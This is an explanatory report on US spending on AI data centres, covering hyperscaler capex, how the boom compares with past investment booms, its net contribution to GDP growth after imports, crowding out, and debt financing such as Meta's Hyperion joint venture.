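# AI data centre spending and its weight in the US economy

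## How much is being spent, and how it is counted

AI data centre spending is what companies invest in the buildings, power supplies and computers for artificial intelligence. A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Data centres have existed for decades, but those now being built for AI use far more power per unit of floor space. A current AI server rack can draw well over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a traditional rack.

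Most of the money comes from a few American technology companies that analysts call hyperscalers because they run data centres on a very large scale. The four biggest are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the parent of Facebook). Some counts add Oracle as a fifth.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. It excludes wages and electricity bills. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces within its borders. US GDP is now about $34 trillion a year. Economists often express an investment boom as a percentage of GDP to compare it with earlier booms, when the economy was smaller. But investment equal to 2.5% of GDP does not make GDP 2.5% larger, because GDP excludes imports and many of the computers come from abroad.

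### What the money buys

*Financing the AI Buildout*, which Columbia Business School finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh wrote for a Brookings Institution conference in September 2026, estimates the cost of a typical AI campus. The example site draws 200 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 170,000 average American households. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of that, leaving 166.7 megawatts for computing. A rack of Nvidia's recent AI chips needs about 142 kilowatts, so the site can run about 1,170 racks at once.

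The building costs about $2.2 billion, the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion. Most of the equipment cost is for racks, at roughly $4 million each. The total is $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for equipment, which scales up to $41 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

Other evidence points to a similar split. Alphabet told investors that servers and networking gear took about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, uses a rule of thumb of three-quarters. The split matters for any comparison with older infrastructure because the equipment has a shorter life than the buildings. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, and its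 data centres between seven and 40.

### What the companies report

Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together spent about $97 billion on capital expenditure in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company results, gives more recent figures for the four largest companies. It puts their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same quarterly figure for Alphabet and the same full-year plans for Amazon and Microsoft. The table shows each company's third-quarter spending beside its guidance, the forecast it gives investors.

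| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

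The October total was slightly lower than July's $720–745 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, though its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance implies that they will spend very roughly as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

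As of 30 October, the companies had not given spending totals for 2027. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expected its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thought at that time that a combined trillion dollars was likely unless the industry deliberately slowed down. On 9 November, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote that analysts' forecasts were still rising, but he left open whether recent events would change them. His post, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), is also the source of the broadest national measure below.

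Company capex is too broad a measure of AI investment in the United States in some ways and too narrow in others. It is a worldwide figure and covers everything a company builds. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex last quarter, or about 65%. Even the cloud spending includes plenty of ordinary storage and web hosting.

Capex also excludes data centres that a hyperscaler uses but does not own. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and to rent the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Other investors supply the remaining $33 billion or so, none of which appears as Meta's capex. Definitions of capex vary too. Amazon's guidance is for cash capex, whereas Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for the company includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants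 treat much like purchases.

### Why published totals differ

Government statisticians measure the same boom by recording what all businesses in the United States invest in each type of asset. Their figures therefore exclude foreign data centres and include smaller builders and outside landlords. But the official categories were not designed with AI in mind, so "computers and peripheral equipment" covers an accountant's new laptop as well as a rack of AI chips.

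Furman adds up US investment in data centre buildings, computers and communications equipment and gets about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Much of that would have happened without the AI boom, so he also calculates how far spending exceeds its 2015 to 2022 trend, extended to the present. In the third quarter of 2026 the excess was about $440 billion a year, or 1.3% of GDP, just over half of the total.

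Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, applies the same subtraction to computers alone, then adds all data centre construction and its own estimate of networking equipment inside data centres. It rejects the official communications series because it mixes data centre switches with telephone networks and office systems. Instead, it estimates the world market from the sales and market share of Arista, a maker of network switches. It assigns 70% of that total to the United States and adds an estimate for Nvidia's specialised networking gear.

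| Measure | Size | What it counts | What in it is not AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four largest companies (Fitzgerald) | $720–740 billion in 2026 | Everything they build or buy, worldwide | Ordinary cloud services; Amazon's other businesses |
| US investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment (Furman) | $840 billion a year; 2.5% of GDP | All business buyers in the US | Office computers, telephone networks, ordinary cloud services |
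| The part of that above the 2015–2022 trend (Furman) | 1.3% of GDP | Spending beyond the earlier path | Any unusual growth in non-AI computing or telecoms |
| Data centres and IT factories (Aldasoro and colleagues) | About 1% of GDP in mid-2025 | Data centres with their equipment, plus plants that make chips and electronics | The factories; ordinary cloud services |
| Servers, buildings and networking for data centres (Epoch AI) | Narrower on networking than Furman's measure | Above-trend computers, all data centre construction, estimated networking | Ordinary data centres; some office computing |

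Subtracting a trend is a crude way to isolate AI spending. The excess overstates it if businesses are buying more ordinary computers than the trend predicts, and understates it if they are postponing ordinary purchases to pay for AI. Epoch AI found that the growth in computer investment since mid-2023 closely follows net US imports of the product categories that cover AI processors and the growth in Nvidia's revenue from American customers, neither of which has much to do with office laptops. That is decent evidence that AI accounts for most of the excess, although the estimate could still be off by a few tenths of a percentage point.

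### The largest boom in American history?

*The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the AI buildout was on track to be the largest economic bet the country has ever made. The claim is based on Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of $10.3 trillion of US investment in the buildout from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year.

He calculates the number from physical capacity. In his central case, companies complete about 183 gigawatts of new data centres by the end of 2032. The country has about 57 gigawatts installed today, according to Schneider (2026), in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. At $41 billion a gigawatt, the new capacity would cost around $7.5 trillion. Most of the other $2.8 trillion presumably goes into a further 117 gigawatts that developers would start in the period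 but finish after 2032. He also assumes that developers never finish another 227 gigawatts.

For comparison, the paper puts spending on railways at 2.24% of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890 and on telecoms and fibre at 1.10% from 1996 to 2003, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The interstate highways took slightly more than 1%. Liaquat Ahamed, a historian of the 1870s railway boom, puts that boom at a compatible 2–3% of GDP in *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (2026).

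AI spending is the largest of these by a wide margin, but its figure is a forecast, while the others measure past spending. The forecast average of 3.63% of GDP is about $1.3 trillion a year. Furman's widest measure, which includes office computers, has so far reached $840 billion. Since the first two years of the period fall short of the average, the later ones would have to exceed it. Current spending is 2.5% of GDP, slightly above the railway average, but the above-trend part is 1.3%, well below it. Both are higher than the telecoms figure, and Furman says that the buildout has already passed that boom. He is more careful than the headlines about the overall ranking, writing that the buildout is "set to be among the largest" peacetime expansions, which excludes wartime mobilisation.

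The AI average covers eight years and the railway average covers 21. Multiplying each average by its number of years gives a rough total of 29% of one year's GDP for AI and 47% for railways. Railways took a smaller share of GDP per year than AI, but more in total.

In an October interview reported by EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh said that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railway estimate may be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock. The AI total includes computers, which are arguably a data centre's equivalent of locomotives and make up two-thirds of the cost. Without them, the projection drops from 3.63% to roughly 1.2% of GDP a year, about half the railway figure. A fair comparison would include the equipment on both sides, since neither a data centre nor a railway is useful without it, but nobody seems to have published one.

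The estimates are not very stable. In the March 2026 draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh put AI at 2.8% of GDP, highways at 1.6% and telecoms at 0.8%. Six months later, the telecoms figure had risen by more than a third, to 1.10%, although that boom was already over and the estimate covered exactly the same years. AI ranked first in both versions, but revisions of this size mean that small gaps in the ranking tell us little.

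The BIS bulletin of January 2026, by Aldasoro and colleagues, seems to contradict all this. It describes the rise in AI investment as "not particularly large by historical standards" and puts it at about 1% of GDP, similar to the American shale oil boom of the mid-2010s and half the size of the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom were more than five times as large as the AI boom, relative to their economies.

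Much of the conflict between the two calculations comes from differences in method. The BIS economists measured how much investment rose during each boom, while Van Nieuwerburgh measures its average level. They also included foreign booms, while he compares only American ones. The BIS economists defined the dot-com boom more broadly than the AI boom. Their dot-com figure covers all business investment in information processing equipment and software from 1994 to 2000, but their AI figure covers only data centres and IT factories. When they applied the broader definition to the present, total IT investment came to 5% of GDP, above its peak in 2000.

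Differences in dates explain much of the rest. The bulletin's data stop in mid-2025, and the four largest companies' quarterly capex grew by 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The bulletin also cited forecasts that data centre spending would rise from 0.5% of GDP to between 0.8% and 1.3% within five years. Furman's somewhat broader above-trend measure reached 1.3% in the third quarter of 2026 and was on course for 1.6% by the end of the year. By June the BIS was itself citing larger precedents. Its annual report drew an explicit parallel with the dot-com crash and the railway mania, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*.

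## Whether the spending drove US economic growth

In a September 2025 post on X, Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software was 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in that period. The rest of the economy, by his calculation, grew at an annual rate of only 0.1%. Commentators soon picked up the figures.

*Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) presented this as a finding about data centres, but the category covers every computer that a business buys, its communications equipment and all of its software. Furman did not think that growth would have been close to zero without the boom, because he expected that lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries. He guessed that this might make up about half of the lost growth. GDP grew at an annual rate of about 1.6%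 in the period, so his guess implies growth of 0.8% or 0.9% without the boom.

Even as accounting, 92% looks high on later data. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), uses the figures available in January 2026. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8% in the second. Furman's category added 7.6 and 4.5 percentage points to the growth of private fixed investment in those quarters. Private fixed investment is about 18% of GDP, so the category added an average of 1.1 points to GDP growth, a little under 70% of the total. The research firm Evercore ISI also got 70%, according to the paper. It is unclear how much of the gap between 70% and 92% comes from revised data and how much from differences in method.

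### Why imports change the answer

A category's contribution to growth is the number of percentage points of GDP growth that statisticians attribute to it. It is roughly the category's share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate, so a small category can make a large contribution if it grows fast enough.

Investment includes foreign goods, but GDP does not. To calculate GDP, statisticians add up what households, businesses, governments and foreign customers buy, then subtract imports. If a company imports a $4 million rack of AI chips, investment rises by $4 million, imports rise by $4 million and GDP stays the same. The subtraction only removes spending already counted in investment, and does not mean that the purchase reduced American output.

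Suppose a spending category equal to 4% of GDP grows by 25%, adding 1 percentage point to GDP growth. If the whole economy grows by 1.1%, the category "accounts for" 91% of growth, and everything else seems to have contributed 0.1 point.

If companies bought three-quarters of the extra equipment abroad, domestic production of the equipment would contribute only 0.25 point to growth. The 91% figure includes the other 0.75 point, which was produced abroad, in the category's contribution but subtracts the matching imports from everything else. If the imports are subtracted from the category instead, everything else contributes 0.85 point rather than 0.1, and the category's share of growth falls from 91% to 23%.

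Something similar happened in 2025, when business purchases of computers grew at an annual rate of 104% in the first quarter and imports of computers and related equipment grew at 236%. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that technology investment, after subtracting technology imports, contributed about 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. The average for the first two quarters, the period Furman had looked at, is 0.45 points, or 28% of growth. Their own estimate for all three quarters is around 20%.

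That is still a lot for a category of this size. But it leaves most of the growth to be explained by other things, above all consumer spending, which contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same three quarters. (Households buy imported goods too, so those figures would also shrink if economists adjusted them in the same way.)

Imports cancel out of GDP only if statisticians count the imported good as investment, and they seem to miss some AI chips. When they treat a chip as an intermediate input, meaning something that a business uses up in making another product, they subtract the import without having added any investment, so measured GDP is too low.

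This could be a large error relative to the growth figures. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI investment will add 0.2 percentage points to US growth in 2027 excluding semiconductor investment and 0.6 points including it, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Carpinelli and colleagues mention another possible gap. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made abroad, and official statistics may not record all of the resulting American income as exports of services.

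### The contribution since late 2025

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) set out a method for tracking AI spending's contribution to US economic growth each quarter. They add investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts, scaled down to exclude estimated consumer purchases.

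The results vary widely between quarters, so a single quarter can give a misleading picture of AI's effect on growth. In the last quarter of 2025, these categories contributed 0.75 point to growth before imports, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Imports subtracted 0.61 point, leaving a net contribution of 0.14 point. In the first quarter of 2026, imports subtracted only 0.45 point, and the net contribution was 0.73 point, about a third of the 2.1% growth. The average net contribution over the two quarters was about 0.4 point.

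I would treat even that average as rough.

The method counts all business software and power facilities, whether or not they are related to AI. It subtracts only imported computers and parts, which make up about half of AI-related imports. The rest includes networking, electrical and cooling equipment.

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that GDP grew faster in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 3.4% on the first official estimate, and that investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. Imports also grew quickly again, so the investment did not necessarily drive the faster growth.

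In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used the second official estimate to compare AI-related investment with AI-related imports. The revision raised both, and he found that they were about equal, so the net contribution on this measure was close to zero.

Chinn's investment figure covers computers and software but leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic. He also subtracts imported semiconductors, some of which the investment figures may not include. Both choices lower his result, so the true contribution was probably positive. Consumer spending still contributed much more. It grew at 3.8% and makes up about two-thirds of GDP, so it added roughly 2.5 percentage points to growth before any adjustment for imports.

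### Simulating an economy without the boom

Subtracting imports gives a better measure of what Americans produced for the boom, but does not show what they would have produced without it. Some of the electricians now wiring data centres, for example, would have been wiring something else. The boom's counterfactual effect is the difference between the actual economy and the same economy without the boom. To estimate it, economists need a model of how the rest of the economy would have responded.

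Furman used FRB/US, a model that the Federal Reserve's staff have relied on for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. His November 2026 simulation of the buildout works as follows:

1. He takes his above-trend measure of spending, which began to rise in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.
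2. He assumes that 75% of it went on imports. The import share is close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and only about 10% for construction. This leaves extra demand for American production of about 0.3% of GDP.
3. The model works out how that demand spreads through the rest of the economy, including its effects on employment and inflation.
4. The Federal Reserve gradually raises interest rates in response to higher inflation and output, which holds back housing and other investment that depends on borrowing.

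GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the buildout, and the unemployment rate was about 0.1 percentage point lower. The final effect on GDP is about the same size as the initial demand for American production, so higher interest rates and other offsets must have roughly cancelled out any further spending that this demand set off.

Furman then adds the effect of rising AI-related share prices, since households tend to spend more when their shares are worth more. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. With this wealth effect included, Furman estimates that GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. Share prices and data centres each account for about half of that 0.6%.

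These effects are on the level of GDP and built up over a little more than two years. Spread over that time, a 0.3% increase adds 0.13 percentage points to annual growth. Furman's 2025 figure implied a far larger effect, since 92% of growth at a 1.6% annual rate would raise GDP by about 0.7% in six months. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Furman's figure included imports, software and the normal growth of IT spending, and it did not account for what the rest of the economy would have done without the spending.

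If above-trend spending stays at the 1.6% of GDP that Furman expects by the end of 2026, the buildout's effect on GDP reaches 0.45% by the end of 2028. If spending instead keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the effect reaches 0.7%.

These results depend most on the import share. Furman says trade data suggest the share could be higher than 75%. At 85%, the initial demand for American production would drop from about 0.33% of GDP to 0.2%, and the final effect would presumably shrink in proportion. The model also assumes that people form their expectations from past patterns in the data, so it leaves out any extra borrowing or investment by households and companies that foresee a richer future with AI.

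The simulation also leaves out productivity gains, both from using AI and from the new data centres themselves. This omission may not be large so far. A review by Federal Reserve economists, mostly completed in June 2026, concluded that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appeared small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the recent pickup in productivity mainly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. It also finds that price increases for memory chips and software were large enough to raise headline inflation, which Furman's simulation does not include as a separate shock.

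Carpinelli and colleagues give more weight to what data centres produce once they open. A chatbot subscription counts towards GDP when a consumer buys it, as does computing power sold to a foreign company. They estimate that a rack costing about $4.5 million to install could rent for $6.6–10.1 million a year at quoted cloud prices, so annual sales from new data centres could soon be as large as the investment in them.

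Technology industries contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, when growth is measured by what each industry produced. That was around 40% of growth in that half-year, which is good reason to think investment figures alone miss part of AI's contribution. But the 40% also covers ordinary technology businesses, and the rental estimate assumes full use at quoted prices, while large customers often negotiate their own prices. Sales to other businesses also add nothing directly to GDP, because they are a cost of producing something else.

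### Whether AI investment displaced other investment

Crowding out occurs when one kind of spending displaces another by competing for the same workers, materials or money. It is more likely when an economy has little spare capacity, and Furman notes that the Federal Reserve already thought the US economy was at full employment when the boom began.

His figures on other investment fit that explanation. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% after adjusting for costs. Factory construction fell by 22%, and office and warehouse construction each fell by 13%. Power construction rose by 6%, probably in part to supply data centres.

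Housing has also been weak, with residential investment falling at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey wrote that data centres had squeezed out home building, but the fall coinciding with a rise in data centre spending is not enough to show that the spending caused it.

Goldman Sachs looked for more direct evidence in an August 2026 report, which the Chinese financial site 中金在线 summarised in *高盛研报：AI总投资近6000亿美元，拉动美国GDP约0.1个百分点* (2026). The bank found almost no statistical relationship between recent changes in AI-related construction and changes in other private nonresidential construction. Construction wages had grown only 1 percentage point faster than average wages over the past year, although electricians' wages had grown faster. Factory building had fallen as projects subsidised under the Biden administration ended, and high housing costs had reduced demand for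 new homes.

The bank estimated that AI spending would displace about $30 billion of other technology investment in 2026, slightly more than $10 billion of other construction and, by raising borrowing costs, about $10 billion of investment. The last figure is based on an estimate that AI companies' bond sales had raised market interest rates by 0.05 percentage point.

Goldman's estimates of displaced investment total about $50 billion. The fall in other private investment that Furman describes is 0.7% of GDP, or around $240 billion a year. The two figures cover different periods, but if Goldman is even roughly right, most of the decline has other causes. Its construction estimate rests on a guess that a quarter of the increase in AI construction displaced something else. The bank also expects more competition for builders if data centre plans go ahead and factory construction recovers.

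### Comparing the estimates

Several other well-known estimates differ from Furman's two results. In August 2025, Renaissance Macro Research calculated that AI data centres had contributed more to growth that year than consumer spending had, according to Lichtenberg. This compares increases in spending; total consumer spending is far larger. The claim is plausible before imports are subtracted, because the broader technology category and consumer spending each contributed about 1.1 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025. After technology imports are subtracted, the category's contribution was less than half of that.

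Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS estimated that data centres and chip factories added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in the three years after 2022. They warned that the estimate might be too high because some of the equipment came from abroad.

In *data center investment moves macro needle*, S&P Global economists Panday and Gruenwald estimate that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percentage point higher than it would have been if technology-related spending had followed its 2011–2022 trend. Furman later also compared actual spending with an earlier trend, but the S&P measure is broader and includes software, research and power construction.

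Goldman Sachs' estimates are among the lowest. Its *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) puts the current net contribution to measured growth at about 0.1 percentage point. The 0.2 point that Reuters reported is the bank's forecast for 2027.

| Estimate | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Furman's 2025 calculation, in Lichtenberg | 92% of growth, first half of 2025 | Growth in all IT equipment and software investment, including imports |
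| Renaissance Macro, in Lichtenberg | More than consumer spending, 2025 to August | Which category added more to growth |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 0.4 point a year after 2022 | Data centres and chip factories, with no import adjustment |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | About 20% of growth, first nine months of 2025 | Technology investment minus technology imports |
| Soto and colleagues | 0.14 point, then 0.73 point, in successive quarters | AI-related categories minus computer imports |
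| Chinn, in Econbrowser | About zero, third quarter of 2026 | Computers and software minus computer and chip imports |
| Goldman Sachs | About 0.1 point in 2026 | Net contribution to officially measured growth |
| Panday and Gruenwald | GDP about 0.5 point larger, second quarter of 2025 | Technology-related spending compared with its earlier trend |
| Furman, 2026 simulation | GDP 0.3% higher, or 0.6% with stock market gains | The whole economy compared with a simulated one without the boom |

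Van Nieuwerburgh has made the bolder claim that the United States would be in recession without data centres. None of the estimates that allow for imports supports this. Soto and colleagues found an unusually large contribution from data centres in the first quarter of 2026, but the economy would still have grown at about 1.4% without it. Furman's simulation, which includes stock market effects, implies that GDP would be 0.6% lower after more than two years, or less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. The claim could hold only if the boom were supporting the rest of the economy in some way that these estimates miss, such as a much stronger effect of share prices on spending.

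## How the spending is financed

Until recently, large technology companies could pay for their data centres with cash from their operations. Free cash flow is what remains of that cash after capital expenditure. If it is negative, a company has to spend its savings, borrow or sell new shares. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the combined free cash flow of the five largest companies will turn negative in 2026.

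*AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), on the New York Fed's research blog Liberty Street Economics, puts the turning point earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, when the largest technology firms first spent more on investment than they earned from operations. That comparison covers one quarter rather than a year. It also seems to use earnings, which are lower than cash flow because companies deduct depreciation from them.

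### Why the companies now borrow

Meta's free cash flow was $43.6 billion for the whole of 2025. It was $784 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's results (2026), and minus $2.12 billion in the third, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue still grew by 26% from a year earlier, to $64.6 billion, but costs rose by 68%.

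Meta's long-term debt, nearly all of it bonds, rose from $58.7 billion at the end of March to $83.7 billion at the end of June. The company was borrowing by choice, since it still had about $90 billion in cash and securities.

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's free cash flow was about minus $9 billion and Microsoft's was about $19 billion. Oracle has the weakest credit of the five companies. In February, the rating agency Moody's rating was Baa2 for Oracle, two steps above junk, and Aaa for Microsoft, the top grade, according to *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). In October, Oracle set limits on further financing.

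Companies could sell new shares instead of borrowing. Aldasoro and colleagues think this is a poor fit for now, because AI share prices are volatile and new shares dilute existing owners' stakes. Debt also lets a company spread the cost of a building over the years it uses the building.

### Who lends, and against what

| Form of finance | Who provides the money | What they have a claim on | Who loses first |
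|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds | The company's general promise to pay | The company's shareholders |
| Leases | A landlord, who has usually borrowed too | Rent for the agreed term | The landlord's owners, then its lenders |
| Private credit | Investment funds that lend directly and keep the loan | The borrower's income, sometimes with collateral | The borrower's owners |
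| Securitised debt | Investors who buy slices of a pool of rents or loans | The income from the pool | Holders of the lowest-ranking slice |
| Chip-backed loans | Funds, insurers and banks | The chips and the rent that a user pays for them | Any owners' equity, then the junior lenders |

A single project often combines several kinds of financing. A landlord might borrow from a private credit fund to build a data centre, lease it to Microsoft and later sell bonds backed by the rent.

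Private credit has grown fastest. Aldasoro and colleagues found that funds had over $200 billion of outstanding loans to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing, and that these made up nearly 8% of all private credit loans. The average AI loan was $169 million, compared with $90 million in other sectors, but AI borrowers paid nearly the same margin over the benchmark interest rate (6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for others).

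The BIS economists suggest that either lenders or shareholders may be mistaken about AI companies, because lenders treat them as no safer than the typical private credit borrower while shareholders price them for outsized profits. This difference is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems, because a lender gets the same interest however well a company does. A risky company with a small chance of enormous profits can therefore deserve both a high share price and an ordinary loan rate. The companies that take $169 million loans from private funds are also mostly not the ones whose shares have driven the stock market.

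Another concern is that lenders who plan to sell their loans for securitisation have less reason to check them carefully. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early work by the economists Pedro Gete and Amparo Mercader, who argue that this way of lending is emerging in data centre mortgages.

### The $1.5 trillion forecast

In 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast that meeting the hyperscalers' extra computing needs would require about $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028, with outside investors supplying about $1.5 trillion. About $1.15 trillion of that outside money would be debt: $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate debt and $150 billion from securitised and other structured debt. The rest would presumably come from investors who buy ownership stakes.

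The overall figure now looks low. Capex at the five largest companies comes to more than $1.2 trillion for 2025 and 2026 together, on current projections. That would leave less than $1.7 trillion for the following two years, or roughly the 2026 rate, and both Amazon and Alphabet have said that they will spend more in 2027. (The comparison is loose because capex includes things other than AI computing.)

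Morgan Stanley's projected mix of financing may also be wrong. Meta took on $25 billion of new long-term debt in one quarter, an eighth of the corporate borrowing that the bank expected for the whole buildout over four years. The BIS economists project less private credit than the bank does, with $300–600 billion outstanding by 2030. Their count covers fund loans to companies that a commercial database classifies as AI, big data or cloud businesses, so it probably misses much of the debt that separate project companies issue.

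### Meta's Hyperion project

Meta has a 20% share in Hyperion, a data centre campus of about 2 gigawatts in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, would own the other 80%. The buildings and their power, cooling and network connections would cost about $27 billion. The computers would add about $56 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's typical prices.

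Van Nieuwerburgh puts the project's assets at about $30 billion and its debt at $27 billion. Meta's figure for development costs is also $27 billion, and press reports often confuse the two. Blue Owl paid about $2.5 billion for its 80% stake, which implies total equity of about $3 billion. The borrower, Beignet, is a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity set up to own one project and borrow against it. It sold bonds to the fund manager PIMCO and other investors.

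Lenders wanted decades of steady payments, but Meta did not want to commit to one site for that long while the technology was changing so fast. They compromised on a series of short leases with a residual value guarantee. Meta will rent the whole campus for four years from 2029, with options to renew until 2049. At each renewal date it can give up some or all of the buildings. Under the guarantee, if Meta leaves within the first 16 years and a building is then worth less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference, subject to certain other conditions. The minimum for the whole campus starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

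The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). It was valuable to them because Hyperion's leverage, the share of its value financed by debt, is 90%, compared with 70–80% for most such projects and 25% for Meta itself at book value. If the campus lost 10% of its value, it would be worth $27 billion, the amount it owes, and the owners' equity would be gone. Lenders would bear any further loss.

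The table shows what would happen if Meta left and the owners sold the campus, using the opening values of the debt and the guarantee.

| Sale value | Left for owners, without the guarantee | Lenders' loss, without the guarantee | Meta's payment, with the guarantee | Lenders' loss, with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $3 billion | None | None | None |
| $27 billion | None | None | $1 billion | None |
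| $21 billion | None | $6 billion | $7 billion | None |
| $15 billion | None | $12 billion | $13 billion | None |

Meta can first decline to renew its lease in 2033, when the minimum will be lower and the debt presumably will be too. If the property lost value while Meta stayed, the owners would have a loss on paper but would still collect rent.

So the lenders are relying mainly on Meta rather than on the data centre's resale value. S&P, another rating agency, rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta itself. This looks fairly safe today, since $28 billion is less than Meta's operations brought in during the second quarter of 2026 alone. But Meta is most likely to leave if demand for AI computing collapses, which is also when the campus would be worth least and Meta would have other losses to cover.

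### Why the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet

Meta would have to put the whole project on its balance sheet if it controlled the activities that most affect the venture's finances. It supervises construction, manages the property and will be the only tenant. But in its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Meta argued that the activity that most affects the venture's finances is finding new tenants or buyers for the campus, and that it does not control this.

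Its auditor, Ernst & Young, marked that judgment as a key audit matter, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026). The label means the judgment was especially difficult to audit, not that the auditor disagreed with it.

Separate accounting rules cover the lease and the guarantee. A lease goes on the balance sheet only when it starts, and Moody's explains that the company then counts a renewal period only if renewal is "reasonably certain", meaning a likelihood above about 70%. The company records a payment under the guarantee only if that payment is probable, which requires that the lease will probably end. If Meta puts the chance of renewal at 60%, it can leave out both the rent for the renewal period and the guarantee.

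Meta would owe nothing if it left while the campus was still worth more than the minimum, so Van Nieuwerburgh is not quite right that one of these two liabilities is certain to materialise. The omission is still large. Meta's renewal decision will also depend on more than rent. Moody's puts the useful life of the main computing equipment at four to six years, so each renewal date could come at about the time Meta has to decide whether to replace the site's computers.

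Meta disclosed in its filing that it could lose at most $45.99 billion on the venture. That consists of the $28 billion guarantee, $12.31 billion of rent for the initial leases, its existing investment of $2.37 billion and about $3.3 billion that it still has to contribute.

Beignet's bonds yield 6.58%, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, which Meta will pay through its rent. He thinks Meta benefits from a higher share price, because investors value it as a fast-growing software company rather than an owner of heavy infrastructure. This assumes that investors largely overlook obligations in the footnotes. Meta's stated reason for the arrangement is flexibility, but the guarantee makes leaving expensive in the circumstances where Meta would most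 want to leave.

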